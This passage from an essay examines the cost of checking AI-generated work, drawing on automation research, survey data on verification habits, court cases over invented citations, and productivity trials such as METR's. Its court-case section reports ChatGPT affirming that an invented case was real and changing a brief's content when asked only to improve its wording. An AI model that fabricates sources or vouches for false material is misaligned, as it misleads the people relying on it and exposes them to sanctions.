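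Woods argued that a user who can only say yes or no to a machine's answer has little control, yet still takes the blame for the outcome. The user is nominally in charge, but the machine in effect makes the decision. Woods called this the responsibility/authority double bind. If wrongly overruling the machine would have severe consequences, the user may never overrule it. Another user may find reasons to reject everything.

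The user could instead solve the problem independently and compare the two answers, but that means doing the whole task again. Woods quotes an account of software that lays out electronic circuits. When the software leaves five wires unconnected, the engineer has to finish the job without knowing why the program put anything where it did, and ends up rethinking the problem from the beginning.

Woods presented an analysis without an experiment, and noted that very little was known about how well people filter someone else's solutions. Later evidence is not encouraging. In *Putting a human in the loop*, people could adjust an algorithm's estimates of other people's performance. They adjusted 64% of the estimates with smaller errors but only 60% of those with the largest errors.

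The manager has more control than Woods's user did, because they can open the files, question the agent and rewrite a sentence. The double bind is therefore fairly mild for a one-page memo, but it gets worse as the work gets longer or the deadline nearer. A manager who receives a 200-page analysis an hour before a meeting can do little more than use it or leave it out.

### When checking is easier than producing

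Some work takes far longer to do than to check. A hard sudoku can take an hour to solve, but anyone can confirm a finished grid in a minute, because the rules cover everything that could be wrong with it.

Mathematical proofs can work the same way. If someone writes a proof in a formal language, a program can confirm that each step follows from the ones before. Finding the proof may have taken years, but the reader only has to check that the formal statement means what they think it means. Code with good tests is similar. The tests run in seconds or minutes, but they cover only the cases someone thought of, so a programmer still has to consider what they leave out.

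*The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) combines this with how new the task is. Its framework is theoretical, but it helps to show where the person's effort goes:

| Work | Can a program check it? | What is left for the person |
|---|---|---|
| Fixing a routine bug | Yes, with good tests | Very little |
| Designing a new algorithm | Yes, with good tests | Deciding what it should do |
| Writing a standard report | Mostly not | Reviewing the result |
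| Product strategy or frontier research | No | Deciding what it should do and reviewing the result |

The revenue memo is a routine report that an agent can write in minutes, but no program can confirm that it is correct and complete.

A market analysis is harder to check. It may predict that a competitor will drop out, which nobody can confirm for a year, and whether it covers the right competitors is a matter of judgment. A reader can check the citations in a literature review by looking up each reference and seeing whether it supports the sentence that cites it. But to find out whether the review has missed an important paper, the reader has to search the literature again.

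The form of the work also makes it harder to check. Ma (2026), in *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs of Generation*, argues that prose hides the structure of an argument. The author knows which evidence supports which claim and what the argument assumes, but writes it all down in an order that reads well. Each reader who wants to check it has to work out the structure again. If an AI system wrote the text, there may be no such structure to recover.

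### The cost of checking the revenue memo

Suppose the memo makes 40 factual statements, and the manager takes two minutes to compare each one with its source. Checking them all takes 80 minutes. The manager catches the invented $6.2 million because no file contains it.

The superseded total matches its source, so the manager also has to look for newer versions of the files to catch it. If the agent used ten files and each search takes three minutes, that adds half an hour.

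To find the missing refund, the manager has to look for facts that the memo should have included. Suppose that producing the memo by hand would have taken two and a half hours to find and read the material and half an hour to write. Searching for omissions means repeating the two and a half hours of finding and reading, and searching email as well.

| Error | What the manager has to do to find it | Time |
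|---|---|---|
| Invented customer figure | Compare all 40 statements with their sources | 80 minutes |
| Superseded total | Look for newer versions of ten files | 30 minutes |
| Missing refund | Search again for anything the memo should mention | 150 minutes or more |

These tasks overlap, because a manager who searches the drive again will also come across newer files. But the search for omissions alone takes most of the three hours the agent was supposed to save.

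Omissions therefore take longer to find than false statements. The time needed to check statements depends on the length of the memo, but the time needed to find omissions depends on how much material the agent could have used. Cutting the memo to 20 statements would halve the time needed to check them, to 40 minutes, but finding omissions would take as long as before. A reviewer can also finish checking the statements, but something else might always be missing.

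Checking is much faster for someone who knows what to look for. An accountant who routinely asks about refunds could search the mailbox for "refund" and find the email in five minutes. People who don't know which fact is missing have to do the long search, and the less they know about the subject, the longer it takes.

AI reviewers also find omissions harder to catch than errors. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) tested models that compare a doctor's AI-written notes with a transcript of the consultation. Each model scored a correct note and a flawed copy, and the study measured how often the flawed copy scored lower. The rate ranged from 79% to 94% across eight designs for added or altered content, but was only 50% to 63% for omissions, where guessing would give 50%. In *Cross-Context Review* (2026), AI reviewers caught 48% of factual errors but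 only 19% of missing items.

Fox and colleagues suggest that an omission gives the model no text to examine. Detection improved when the model first listed the facts in the transcript and then looked for each one in the note, which supports this explanation. The better of their two methods still caught only 36.9% of the notes with omissions.

People don't always find omissions harder to catch than other errors. Fox and colleagues cite a study in which doctors reviewing notes with planted errors caught both about as often. Doctors know what a note should contain, and a consultation has a beginning and an end. The result suggests that omissions are easier to find in work with a fixed format and a single source. The manager has neither a standard list of contents for the memo nor a complete record of the quarter, so the study gives little reason to expect the same there.

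### How checking an agent differs from checking a colleague

Managers have always had to check other people's work. Axios points out that employees wrote bad memos and slide decks long before AI, and the research on baggage screening and expert systems is older than today's language models. A human analyst could also have used the July spreadsheet and missed the refund.

The biggest change is in who answers for the work. Woods observed that people who refer a problem to a human specialist generally hand over responsibility along with authority. A manager can rely on an accountant's figures partly because the accountant will have to defend them. A manager who uses an agent hands over authority but is still responsible for the work.

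Polished work has also become weaker evidence of care. Ma argues that producing a plausible scientific paper used to take expertise and time, which kept out some unreliable work. The same was true of a ten-page market analysis. Now anyone can produce one in minutes, while reading it properly takes as long as before. Some people fake signs of effort. In *The Fabricated Front* (2026), one worker describes removing filler from AI-written reports and perhaps adding a grammatical error, so colleagues will think a person wrote them.

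The sender of AI-generated work may also be unable to answer questions about it, whereas an analyst can usually explain where a number came from and what they left out. *An Endless Stream of AI Slop* (2026), a study of how software developers discuss AI-generated code, found complaints that some contributors didn't understand their own submissions well enough to evaluate them, and that the burden fell on reviewers. A reviewer who asks such a contributor a question may get another AI-generated answer, which also needs checking.

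Colleagues who pass on AI-generated work have a reason to check it first, because bad work can hurt their reputations. In BetterUp's survey, half of the respondents saw people who sent them workslop as less capable, and 32% were less willing to work with them again. Someone who uses an agent directly has to do all the checking themselves.

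## Why users keep re-checking, and when they stop

The manager can't tell a good memo from a bad one by its tone, so they have to decide whether to trust each new one. They can check every memo, some of them, or none. A user may start by checking everything and later stop, which can be sensible even while the agent still makes mistakes.

### When a check pays

A check is worth doing if it saves more than it costs. For a single output, that means:

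error rate × detection rate × loss > cost of checking

The error rate is the chance that the output contains an error. The detection rate is the chance that the check finds an existing error, and the loss is the harm a missed error causes.

Suppose a missed error in a memo takes 400 minutes to fix later, and a 12-minute check catches 80% of errors. If 5% of memos contain an error, a check saves 0.05 × 0.8 × 400 = 16 minutes on average, more than the 12 it takes, so the manager should check every memo. If a better agent gets only 2% of memos wrong, a check saves 6.4 minutes on average but still takes 12, so the manager should stop checking. The break-even error rate is 12/(0.8 × 400), or 3.75%.

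Above that rate, users never stop checking. A manager who confirms that one memo is right learns very little about the next, which may draw on different files.

The rule also explains why people rarely look for omissions like the missing refund. Comparing the memo's figures with its files can't reveal the refund, and a search that could find it takes at least 150 minutes. If missing such an omission loses 400 minutes, even a 150-minute search that always succeeded would save time on average only if more than 37.5% of memos had one.

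### Fewer errors, more of them undetected

When the better agent leads the manager to stop checking, more errors get through than before. For 1,000 memos, the figures are:

| Agent and user | Errors made | Errors missed | Minutes spent checking | Minutes lost to missed errors | Total minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% wrong, no checks | 50 | 50 | 0 | 20,000 | 20,000 |
| 5% wrong, every memo checked | 50 | 10 | 12,000 | 4,000 | 16,000 |
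| 2% wrong, every memo checked | 20 | 4 | 12,000 | 1,600 | 13,600 |
| 2% wrong, no checks | 20 | 20 | 0 | 8,000 | 8,000 |

With the better agent, the number of missed errors doubles from 10 to 20, but the total time lost halves. Checking everything would leave four missed errors, but it would take 5,600 minutes more than it saved.

Missed errors jump when the agent's error rate drops below the break-even point of 3.75%, because the manager stops checking. About 7.5 errors per 1,000 memos get through just above that rate, and 37.5 just below it. At a 5% error rate, the manager still checks and 10 get through. Without checking, the number doesn't fall to 10 until the agent is wrong only 1% of the time, so an agent with an error rate between 1% and 3.75% leaves more undetected errors than one that is wrong 5% of the time.

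In practice, the manager may have reason to stop checking sooner, because people miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare. If the detection rate fell to 50% at an error rate of 2%, a check would save only four minutes.

Over-reliance means accepting output that a worthwhile check would have rejected. The 20 errors the manager misses when the agent is wrong 2% of the time don't count, because checking that agent isn't worthwhile. If the manager trusted the agent that is wrong 5% of the time, 40 of the 50 missed errors would count, because a worthwhile check would have caught them.

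If users can stop checking outputs that aren't worth checking, the burden of checking isn't enough to conclude that AI at work is "simply much more trouble than it's worth". Wilkins (2026) draws that conclusion from the burden of checking in *AI Is Still So Riddled With Errors*.

### When someone else bears the loss

As long as the user bears the whole loss from errors and knows the error rate, a more accurate agent can't increase the total burden of errors and checking. The user picks the less burdensome option, checking or not checking, and neither becomes more burdensome as errors become rarer.

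This changes if part of the loss falls on other people. Suppose the colleagues who receive the memo bear half of the 400 minutes, and the manager thinks only about the other 200. The manager's break-even error rate then rises to 7.5%. Now suppose the agent improves from 8% wrong to 6% wrong:

| Per memo | 8% wrong, manager checks | 6% wrong, manager stops |
|---|---|---|
| Cost to the manager | 15.2 minutes | 12 minutes |
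| Cost to colleagues | 3.2 minutes | 12 minutes |
| Total | 18.4 minutes | 24 minutes |

The manager saves about three minutes per memo, but the colleagues lose almost nine, so in this case the better agent makes the company worse off.

### Learning the error rate from a sample

If every memo were equally important and equally likely to be wrong, a manager following the rule would check all of them or none. Checking a sample makes sense when some memos matter more than others, or when the manager has to estimate the error rate.

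Estimating the error rate reliably takes many checks. If 5% of memos are wrong and a check catches 80% of errors, five checks in a row have an 82% chance of finding nothing. To be 95% confident that the error rate is below the break-even point of 3.75%, the manager needs about 100 checks in a row that find no errors, which takes 20 hours. By then the developer may have replaced the model, and the old results may no longer apply.

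Misjudging an agent's error rate wastes time whether the estimate is too low or too high. A manager who trusts an agent that is wrong 5% of the time loses four minutes per memo compared with checking. Continuing to check an agent that is wrong only 2% of the time wastes more, at 5.6 minutes per memo compared with stopping.

### How people say they decide

In *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations*, Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe (2025) surveyed 192 people online, mostly in Germany and Switzerland, about their use of ChatGPT. Of these, 38% said they always verified what it told them, 51% said they did so selectively, and 11% said they never did.

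A quarter of the participants tied their checking to the consequences of a mistake. One said that whether to check depended on how much a wrong answer would matter, how well they could judge the answer from their own knowledge, and how illogical it seemed. In the rule, these are the loss, the part of a check that takes no effort, and a rough guess at the error rate.

Several others checked only when an answer seemed strange, which catches absurd errors but not plausible ones like the memo's superseded total.

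About two thirds of the users had noticed hallucinations. Even so, 49% said hallucinations had not changed their trust, while 31% described a significant loss of trust. Some of that loss probably happened during the survey, which showed participants an example of a hallucination. One participant had relied on ChatGPT to summarise many texts and considered giving it up after seeing the example.

### What people do when someone is watching

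In *Although Powerful, it's not Infallible*, Visani Scozzi, Makri and Madhyastha (2026) watched 16 academic researchers, most of them PhD students, spend 30 minutes using a language model for their own research. The participants thought aloud while the team recorded their screens, and they learned only afterwards that the study was about verification.

The participants often weighed the effort of a check against its value. Six noticed inaccuracies and left them uncorrected. One saw that an answer listed GPT-4 instead of GPT-4V, the model used in the paper, but ignored the error because it made no difference to the task. The same person investigated where some data came from, because the task was to understand the dataset.

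Six participants put off checking until they needed the information for something like a paper or thesis. If only one fact in five ends up in the paper, waiting avoids 80% of the checks. But Visani Scozzi and colleagues warn that the later check may never happen.

Participants checked summaries of papers they knew when something clashed with what they remembered, but often accepted summaries of papers that were new to them. They were therefore less likely to check the summaries in which they were also less able to spot an error just by reading.

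One successful check could also end the checking. A participant who had received inaccurate quotations looked up a later one and found both halves of it in the source, in separate sentences. The participant then accepted the next two quotations without checking, although a single success was a weak reason to stop.

Some answers made checking harder by seeming relevant. They opened by paraphrasing the question, so participants expected the rest to address it. One participant asked for papers on storytelling in design for health conditions. When the papers turned out to be about something else, the participant reread the whole conversation to see whether their request had caused the mistake.

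Some checks also went wrong. A research tool wrongly labelled a paper a systematic review. A participant who distrusted the tool's chatbot still believed the label, and discarded the paper because reviews weren't useful for the task. Another participant asked three times for sources and received invented references in proper academic format.

The study probably understates how often people skip checks, because thinking aloud captures conscious decisions and most quick decisions not to verify went unspoken. Most participants also used GPT-4o, now an old model, so the kinds of errors they saw may be less common today.

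### Why surveys disagree

In a survey of more than 400 engineers and engineering students, nearly nine in ten verified AI output before relying on it, according to Allwork.Space's *86% of U.S. Engineers Use AI but Only 6% Fully Trust It* (2026).

Other surveys seem to find the opposite. Lockey and Gillespie (2025), in *AI 'workslop' is creating unnecessary extra work*, report from their global study that 66% of employees who use AI at work have relied on its output without evaluating it. Cawley (2026), in *This is a training and trust problem, not an AI problem*, made a stronger claim at the end of October 2026, in a headline that "barely any workers" verify what AI tells them. That headline could describe people who never check or people who don't check every time, which are very different groups.

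Much of the disagreement comes from the wording of the questions. The 66% in the global study had skipped a check at some point, but the figure doesn't show how often. In the survey by Ryser and colleagues, 62% did not always verify. A 2026 survey by Resume Now, which sells tools for writing CVs, found that 40% of workers review AI output every time, so about 60% don't. The three results are nearly the same, although one sounds like negligence and the other two like diligence.

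The meaning of a figure can also change when someone repeats it. Ryser and colleagues cite the global study as showing that 66% of employees "rely on LLM outputs without verifying accuracy". This wording suggests that those employees usually skip checking, but the figure is the share who had done so.

Epoch AI's *One in five US workers now delegates tasks to AI* (2026) surveyed 1,106 employed adults, using a panel recruited at random from US addresses, and asked how much they edited AI outputs. Workers used 66% of outputs unchanged or with minor edits, and heavily reworked or mostly redid 5%. The sample is better than most, but editing rates don't measure checking. A manager could spend an hour confirming that a memo is right or forward it unread, and make no edits in either case.

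| Survey | What people reported | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Lockey and Gillespie | Having relied on output without evaluating it | 66% |
| Resume Now | Reviewing output every time | 40% |
| Ryser and colleagues | Always verifying | 38% |
| Ryser and colleagues | Verifying always or selectively | 89% |
| Kelley and colleagues | Checking at least some of the time | About 75% |
| Allwork.Space | Verifying before relying on output | Nearly 90% |
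| Epoch AI | Using outputs with minor edits at most | 66% of outputs |

Wording doesn't explain everything. Ryser and colleagues also cite a survey by the consulting firm EY in which only 27% of users in Germany verified AI content. Their own participants, two thirds of whom lived in Germany, reported far more checking. They were probably more careful than most, since the researchers recruited them through their university, LinkedIn and email, and 82% already knew about hallucinations.

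Checking is also more worthwhile when the stakes are high and when the user knows the subject. An engineer's wrong number can cause serious damage, and an engineer can often recalculate it quickly. Someone asking about an unfamiliar subject needs much longer to check the answer and is more likely to miss an error.

Seniority may matter too. *Executives are more likely to trust AI over themselves* (Peck, 2026) reports a survey of 5,002 US office workers who use AI. In the survey, 32.8% of executives and 34.8% of managers trusted AI more than their own judgment, compared with 16.3% of staff who manage nobody. Brian Elliott, who co-wrote the survey report, suggests that AI is good at executive summaries and less good at the specific problems other staff face. Executives may therefore see fewer of its errors, and they may also leave more of the repair work to others. However, the survey measured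 trust, not what people did with the output.

People can skip checking AI's work even when they don't trust it. HRD's *Less than 1 in 5 workers trust AI without human oversight* reports that only 17% of 1,000 US adults who use AI at work thought it could run with minimal human involvement. Melbourne Business School's *Key findings on AI at work and in education* reports that trust in AI across 17 countries has fallen since 2022 while its use has grown. Nine of the 16 researchers in the think-aloud study said they didn't trust language models but used them because they were useful.

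All of these surveys rely on self-reports. Some of Ryser and colleagues' participants said they always verified ChatGPT's output, then admitted to relying on its summaries uncritically.

### Complacency

Long before language models, psychologists studied a similar problem in aviation called automation complacency, which means monitoring a machine too little because it usually works. In *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993), people did flight-simulation tasks by hand while an automatic system monitored the engines for faults. They caught about a third of the faults the system missed when its reliability stayed constant, compared with about four fifths when its reliability kept changing. People whose only task was to watch for faults missed very few.

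Users of agents are more like the people with several tasks, because they usually delegate work so they can do something else. An agent that performs steadily may also make them less watchful than one whose quality visibly varies.

Missing a rare fault doesn't prove that someone was complacent. The psychologist Neville Moray argued that a person who seldom looks at a dependable machine may be dividing their attention correctly. To show complacency, a study has to establish how much checking was worthwhile and that people did less. By this standard, a manager who stops checking an agent that is wrong 2% of the time isn't complacent.

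*The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking* (Lee, Sarkar and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 319 knowledge workers, who described 936 examples of using AI at work. People who were more confident in the AI's ability to do a task reported less critical thinking, and people who were more confident in their own ability reported more. This could be complacency, but it could also be sensible, since people may have been confident in the AI on tasks it does well.

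Experiments give better evidence that the effort of checking affects how much people rely on AI. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023) had 731 people solve mazes with a simulated AI that was sometimes wrong. An explanation of the AI's answer reduced over-reliance when the maze was hard, because following the explanation took less effort than solving the maze, but it made little difference when the maze was easy. People also accepted fewer wrong answers when they could earn a bonus for being right.

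Similarly, if the agent explained how it added up revenue, users could check its arithmetic faster, but the explanation wouldn't show them that a refund was missing.

### Invented cases in court filings

Lawyers have strong reasons to check what a language model writes. Looking up a court decision takes a few minutes and nearly always shows whether it exists, and a judge may fine a lawyer who cites one that doesn't. Suppose a search takes three minutes and catches 95% of invented cases, and the lawyer loses 2,000 minutes to each one that gets through. Checking then saves time on average if more than about one citation in 630 is invented.

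Some lawyers skip the check anyway. In 2023, a federal judge in New York fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 in *Mata v. Avianca* for citing six decisions that ChatGPT had invented. One of the lawyers had asked ChatGPT whether one of the cases was real, and ChatGPT had replied that it was.

In September 2025, in *Noland v. Land of the Free*, a California appeals court fined a lawyer $10,000 for filing an opening brief in which 21 of the 23 case quotations were invented. The lawyer had drafted the brief, used ChatGPT to improve the writing, and filed it without reading the new version. He may have thought that asking for better wording was too safe to need a check, but ChatGPT had also changed the content.

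Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher in Paris, keeps a public database of decisions about AI-invented material in court filings. It had passed 500 cases by the end of 2025. We can't tell from this count how often lawyers fail to check, because nobody knows how many filings involved AI and contained no invented material. Courts are also unusually good at exposing these errors, since opposing lawyers and judges look up the same citations.

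Published reports can attract similar scrutiny. Lockey and Gillespie recount that Deloitte Australia apologised in October 2025 for AI-generated errors in an A$440,000 report for the federal government. Readers of an internal revenue memo have less reason to check its figures, so an error there can go unnoticed for much longer.

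## How much time checking takes, according to surveys and trials

Some critics argue that checking AI's work uses up all the time that AI saves. Testing this requires separating the gross saving from the net saving. The gross saving is the time AI cuts from producing the work. The net saving is what remains after subtracting the time the user spends supplying context, checking the result and correcting it.

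The revenue memo takes three hours to write by hand. If the manager spends five minutes writing a request to the agent, the gross saving is 175 minutes. Comparing every statement with its source and looking for newer files takes 110 minutes, which leaves a net saving of 65 minutes. Searching for omissions could take those 65 minutes too. If a survey asked how much time the agent saved, the manager could answer "nearly three hours", "about an hour" or "none", depending on how they understood the question.

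### Glean's Work AI Index

The most detailed figures on where users' time goes come from the Glean survey that estimated that workers spend 2.3 hours a week supplying context. According to Glean's *Workers Say AI Saves 11 Hours a Week* (2026), the survey ran between December 2025 and January 2026, with half of the workers in the US and a quarter each in the UK and Australia. Workers said that AI automation saved them roughly 11 hours a week and that they spent 6.4 hours a week on "botsitting", Glean's term for giving AI context, supervising its output, debugging its mistakes and moving between tools.

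Those 6.4 hours were 37% of the time they spent with AI, which implies a total of about 17 hours a week. Producing work with AI took 36% of the total, and learning tools and building agents took 27%. In hours, that comes to:

| Activity | Hours a week | Part of the verification burden? |
|---|---|---|
| Supplying context | 2.3 | No |
| Supervising output | 2.2 | Yes |
| Debugging mistakes | 1.7 | Yes |
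| Other botsitting, or rounding | 0.2 | Unclear |
| Producing work with AI | About 6.2 | No |
| Learning tools and building agents | About 4.7 | No |

Checking and correcting take about 3.9 of the 11 hours saved, or 35%. Glean also reports that 36% of AI sessions need substantial rework or a complete restart. Debugging seems to be the most tiring part. Workers were 40% more likely to feel worn out by AI for every additional 10% of their AI time they spent debugging.

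The 3.9 hours people spend on checking may be less than the work needs. In the same survey, 41% said they sometimes deliver AI-generated work they couldn't explain, and 12% said they deliver output they believe is wrong.

### Whether the 11 hours are gross or net

Glean treats the 11 hours as a gross saving, since it says that more than half of that time "comes back in another form". But its announcement doesn't include the wording of the question, and some workers may have subtracted their checking before they answered. The net saving depends heavily on what they had already allowed for:

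| Time that the 11 hours do not yet allow for | Net saving per week |
|---|---|
| None | 11 hours |
| Checking and correcting | 7.1 hours |
| All botsitting | 4.6 hours |
| All botsitting, learning tools and building agents | About zero |

The gains could disappear under the least favourable interpretation, but checking would account for only about a third of the loss. Most of the rest would come from supplying context and learning the tools, and learning should take less time as people gain experience.

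The 11 hours may not measure savings. The workers in the survey also said that AI automates 27% of their output, and 27% of a 40-hour week is 10.8 hours. This may be a coincidence, but if one figure came from the other, the 11 hours would be the time that the automated work used to take, with nothing deducted for time spent using AI. Nobody could then work out the net saving, because workers also use AI for work that they don't fully automate.

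### Tools with and without context

Just over half of the workers (53%) said that their AI tools couldn't reach important information they needed. Glean compared people whose tools lacked context with people whose tools had it:

| Share of workers who | Context-poor tools | Context-rich tools |
|---|---|---|
| Feel worn out by AI | 50% | 18% |
| Clean up after AI at least weekly | 35% | 24% |
| Deliver AI work they can't explain | 54% | 26% |
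| Use unapproved AI tools | 53% | 21% |

Glean sells software that connects AI to a company's documents and messages, so this result favours its own product. The comparison is also only a correlation. Some workers may lack context because they use unapproved tools, which usually can't open company files. Tired workers may judge their tools more harshly, and an employer that connects its tools well may also train its staff well.

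Better access to information plausibly reduces errors, because an agent that can search email might find the missing refund. But the smallest difference in the table, 11 percentage points, is for weekly cleaning up, the item closest to correcting errors. To measure how much checking time better access saves, Glean would have to give it to randomly chosen workers and compare their hours with everyone else's.

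### Interviews with 80,508 Claude users

Anthropic collected a much larger set of opinions. For one week in December 2025, it invited everyone with a Claude account to be interviewed by a version of Claude. *What 81,000 people want from AI* reports on interviews with 80,508 people in 159 countries. Anthropic used Claude to sort their answers into categories.

The interviewer asked whether AI could develop in ways that went against what people wanted or valued. The most common concern was unreliability, which 26.7% of people raised, ahead of jobs and the economy at 22.3%. Unreliability includes hallucinations, fake citations, and checking that takes so much effort that it defeats the purpose of using AI. Anthropic doesn't give separate figures for these, so it's unclear how many people were worried about checking. Some complaints about checking also appear under other concerns. For example,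 Anthropic lists under misinformation one American's comment that an assistant that sounds sure but is often wrong creates "a permanent 'fact-check tax'".

A later part of the analysis comes closer to the question of time. Anthropic looked for certain benefits and harms anywhere in each interview, and noted whether people had experienced them or only expected them:

| Benefit or harm | Had experienced it | Expected it | Total |
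|---|---|---|---|
| Saving time | 37% | 13% | 50% |
| Illusory productivity | 17% | 1% | 18% |
| Better decisions | 19% | 3% | 22% |
| Unreliability that harms decisions | 29% | 8% | 37% |

"Illusory productivity" means losing time because of AI, either to checking its work or because others expect more from people who have it. For example, a freelance software engineer in France complained of having to run faster and faster to stay in place, which is about expectations rather than errors. The share who had lost time to checking is therefore probably well below 17%, while more than twice that share had saved time. Some people, especially freelancers and small-business owners, had both saved and lost time.

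People can also benefit from a tool they know is unreliable. Nearly half of the lawyers had encountered unreliability themselves, yet lawyers also reported the highest rate of better decisions thanks to AI.

The people in the sample probably view AI more favorably than the average person who has tried it, because they were all active Claude users. Anyone who found that checking used up all the time saved would have had good reason to quit before December. The interviewer also asked about hopes before concerns, and the company that ran the study sells Claude. The percentages are shares of people who mentioned a given topic, so they don't measure how many hours anyone gained or lost.

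### What scientists report

*AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026), by researchers at Google, Google DeepMind, MIT FutureTech and several universities, asked more directly about checking in a survey of 637 active scientists in the US and the UK. The scientists reported saving nearly seven hours a week on average and putting most of that time back into research.

In Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, Codreanu says that 89% of the scientists who save time with AI spend more than a tenth of the saved time checking its output, and 46% spend more than a quarter. If 46% spend exactly 25%, another 43% spend exactly 10%, and the other 11% spend nothing, the average is about 16%, which is the minimum consistent with these figures. For someone who saves seven hours a week, 16% is about 1.1 hours of checking. The true average is higher, but the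 figures don't show by how much.

It is also unclear whether the seven hours already allow for checking. Campus Technology's *AI's Productivity Gains in Science Tempered by Time Spent Validating Outputs* (2026) describes them as the average among researchers who reported net savings, but Codreanu describes checking as a share of the saved time, which suggests that it has not yet been subtracted. Codreanu's percentages also cover only people who save time. They exclude scientists whose checking used up the whole saving, so they can't be used to estimate how often that happens.

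The survey has two other weaknesses. Google sells AI to scientists, and the researchers recruited participants through online panels, which may include too many frequent AI users.

Codreanu also points out that checking differs between fields. A mathematician can test a proof against formal rules, but a biologist checking a predicted protein function has to make the protein in a laboratory and test it in a living system. About 44% of the scientists said their main bottleneck had moved to later stages of research, such as experiments and data collection, and 41% had a growing backlog of untested hypotheses. Some of the checking that AI's ideas require has therefore not been done yet, so nobody has reported the hours it will take.

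Usage records avoid some of the problems of relying on memory and guesswork. Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, analysed more than half a million messages that 1,819 academic scientists sent to ChatGPT. On average, the scientists asked for clarification, checking or revision after about a third of their requests. Within the same kind of task, they did so more often when the request needed more scientific expertise.

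This can't be converted into hours of checking, however. A request to shorten a paragraph counts as a follow-up even though it doesn't involve any checking, and time spent looking up ChatGPT's references in a library doesn't appear in the messages.

### Reviewing more and still saving time

For *AI at Work* (2026), the consulting firm BCG surveyed office workers at companies with at least $100 million in revenue. Of 11,749 respondents, 52% agreed that AI had increased the time they spent reviewing and correcting AI output, and 25% disagreed. Anyone who had no AI output to review a few years ago and now reviews some would have to agree, even if the reviewing takes little time. The survey doesn't show how much longer the reviewing takes.

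In the same group, 52% of regular users said they saved at least eight hours a week. The share was 60% for leaders and 42% for staff who manage nobody. Leaders may get more out of AI, or they may have their staff do the checking. BCG didn't publish how reviewing time relates to savings for individual workers, so readers can't tell whether the people who review most also save least.

Two thirds of the respondents said AI had taken over simpler tasks and left them with complex, high-stakes ones. Among regular users, 41% reported more mental strain, so workers can feel that their jobs have become harder even if AI saves them a day a week.

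### Checking in Kenya and Nigeria

Nearly all these figures on hours come from rich countries, and checking an answer online takes longer where the connection is slow and mobile data is expensive. In *Alignment Debt*, Oyemike, Akpan and Hervé-Berdys (2025) surveyed 411 AI users in Kenya and Nigeria. "Alignment debt" is their term for the extra work users have to do when an AI system doesn't fit their language, culture, internet connection or need for reliable information.

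About 85% of the respondents checked AI output against other sources, mostly with Google. Among people who had complained of wrong answers, misinformation or missing sources, 91.5% checked, compared with 80.8% of the others. Oyemike and colleagues interpret checking as a response to unreliable output. Checking could also lead to complaints, since people who check more will find more wrong answers.

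Users who complained of weak signals or slow loading checked slightly less often than others (80.7% against 87.2%). The difference is small enough to be chance, but there is good reason to expect it, since checking online relies on the same poor connection. In the earlier example, a 12-minute check of a memo was worthwhile if more than 3.75% of memos contained an error. If a slow connection doubles the time to 24 minutes, that threshold doubles to 7.5%. A user with a slow connection could therefore reasonably skip some checks that would be worthwhile on a faster one.

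People with more kinds of problem also consulted more sources on average, from 1.5 for those with one kind to 3.5 for those with all four. But only six people had all four, and the typical user in every other group consulted one source.

These users were probably better placed than most to check AI answers. Oyemike and colleagues recruited them through social media and professional networks, about 95% were under 35, and 85% had been to college or university. The survey measured whether people checked and how many sources they used, but not how long it took. It also had no comparison group in a richer country, so it can't show how much heavier the burden of checking is in Kenya or Nigeria.

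### METR's trial with early-2025 tools

A randomised trial can measure the net effect without asking anyone to estimate it. METR ran one with experienced open-source developers, programmers who work on software whose code is public. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, recruited 16 of them, who had worked on their projects for an average of five years. The trial worked like this:

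1. Each developer listed real tasks from their own project, such as fixing a bug or adding a feature, and predicted how long each would take with and without AI.
2. The researchers assigned each task at random to allow or forbid AI. There were 246 tasks in all, which took two hours on average.
3. When they could use AI, developers mostly chose the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, which were leading models at the time.
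4. Developers worked until they were satisfied, submitted the code for review by a colleague on the project, and made any changes the reviewer wanted.
5. They recorded how long all of this took.

The measured time includes writing requests, waiting, checking and correcting. The projects also had strict standards, so developers couldn't save much time by submitting careless work.

Developers took 19% longer when they could use AI. They had expected it to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had saved them 20%. On a task that would take 100 minutes without AI, a typical developer would spend 119 minutes with it but believe the task would have taken about 149 minutes without it.

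Checking AI's output was part of the reason the developers were slower with AI, but probably not the main one. Becker and colleagues labelled screen recordings of the work and found that the developers spent 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up AI output, or about 11 of the 119 minutes. Without that checking, the task would still have taken 108 minutes, which is longer than without AI. The 9% may be too low, because the researchers counted testing and debugging separately, and some of that must have been checking AI's code too.

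Becker and colleagues found evidence for five causes of the slowdown. One was the AI's low reliability, with developers accepting fewer than 44% of its suggestions. Another was that the AI lacked unwritten knowledge about the project, the kind of gap that causes incomplete-context errors. The others were the developers' over-optimism about AI, their own deep knowledge of the code, and the size and complexity of the projects, which averaged more than a million lines. A programmer new to a small project might well have been faster with the same tools, and Becker and colleagues warn against applying the result to all programming.

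*Engineering Signals of Human-AI Collaboration in the Agentic Coding Era* (2026) cites three earlier field experiments in which 4,867 developers completed 26% more tasks with AI, with larger gains for less experienced developers. But task counts can rise without any gain in productivity, because, as Becker and colleagues point out, a developer can split one change into three smaller ones. METR avoided this by having developers define each task before they knew whether they could use AI.

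### METR's follow-up

METR began a second trial in August 2025, with newer tools and 57 developers, ten of them from the first trial. METR (2026) reported the results in February:

| Developers | Change in time with AI | Range that fits the data |
|---|---|---|
| Original trial, early 2025 | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer |
| Returning developers, late 2025 | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
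| New developers, late 2025 | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

Both of the new ranges include zero, so the second trial doesn't prove that AI saved time. But METR thinks it probably did, and by more than these estimates, because the trial left out many of the tasks on which AI helped most. Some developers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI, and between 30% and 50% of those who did take part held back some tasks that they didn't want to do by hand. One said they avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take them 20.

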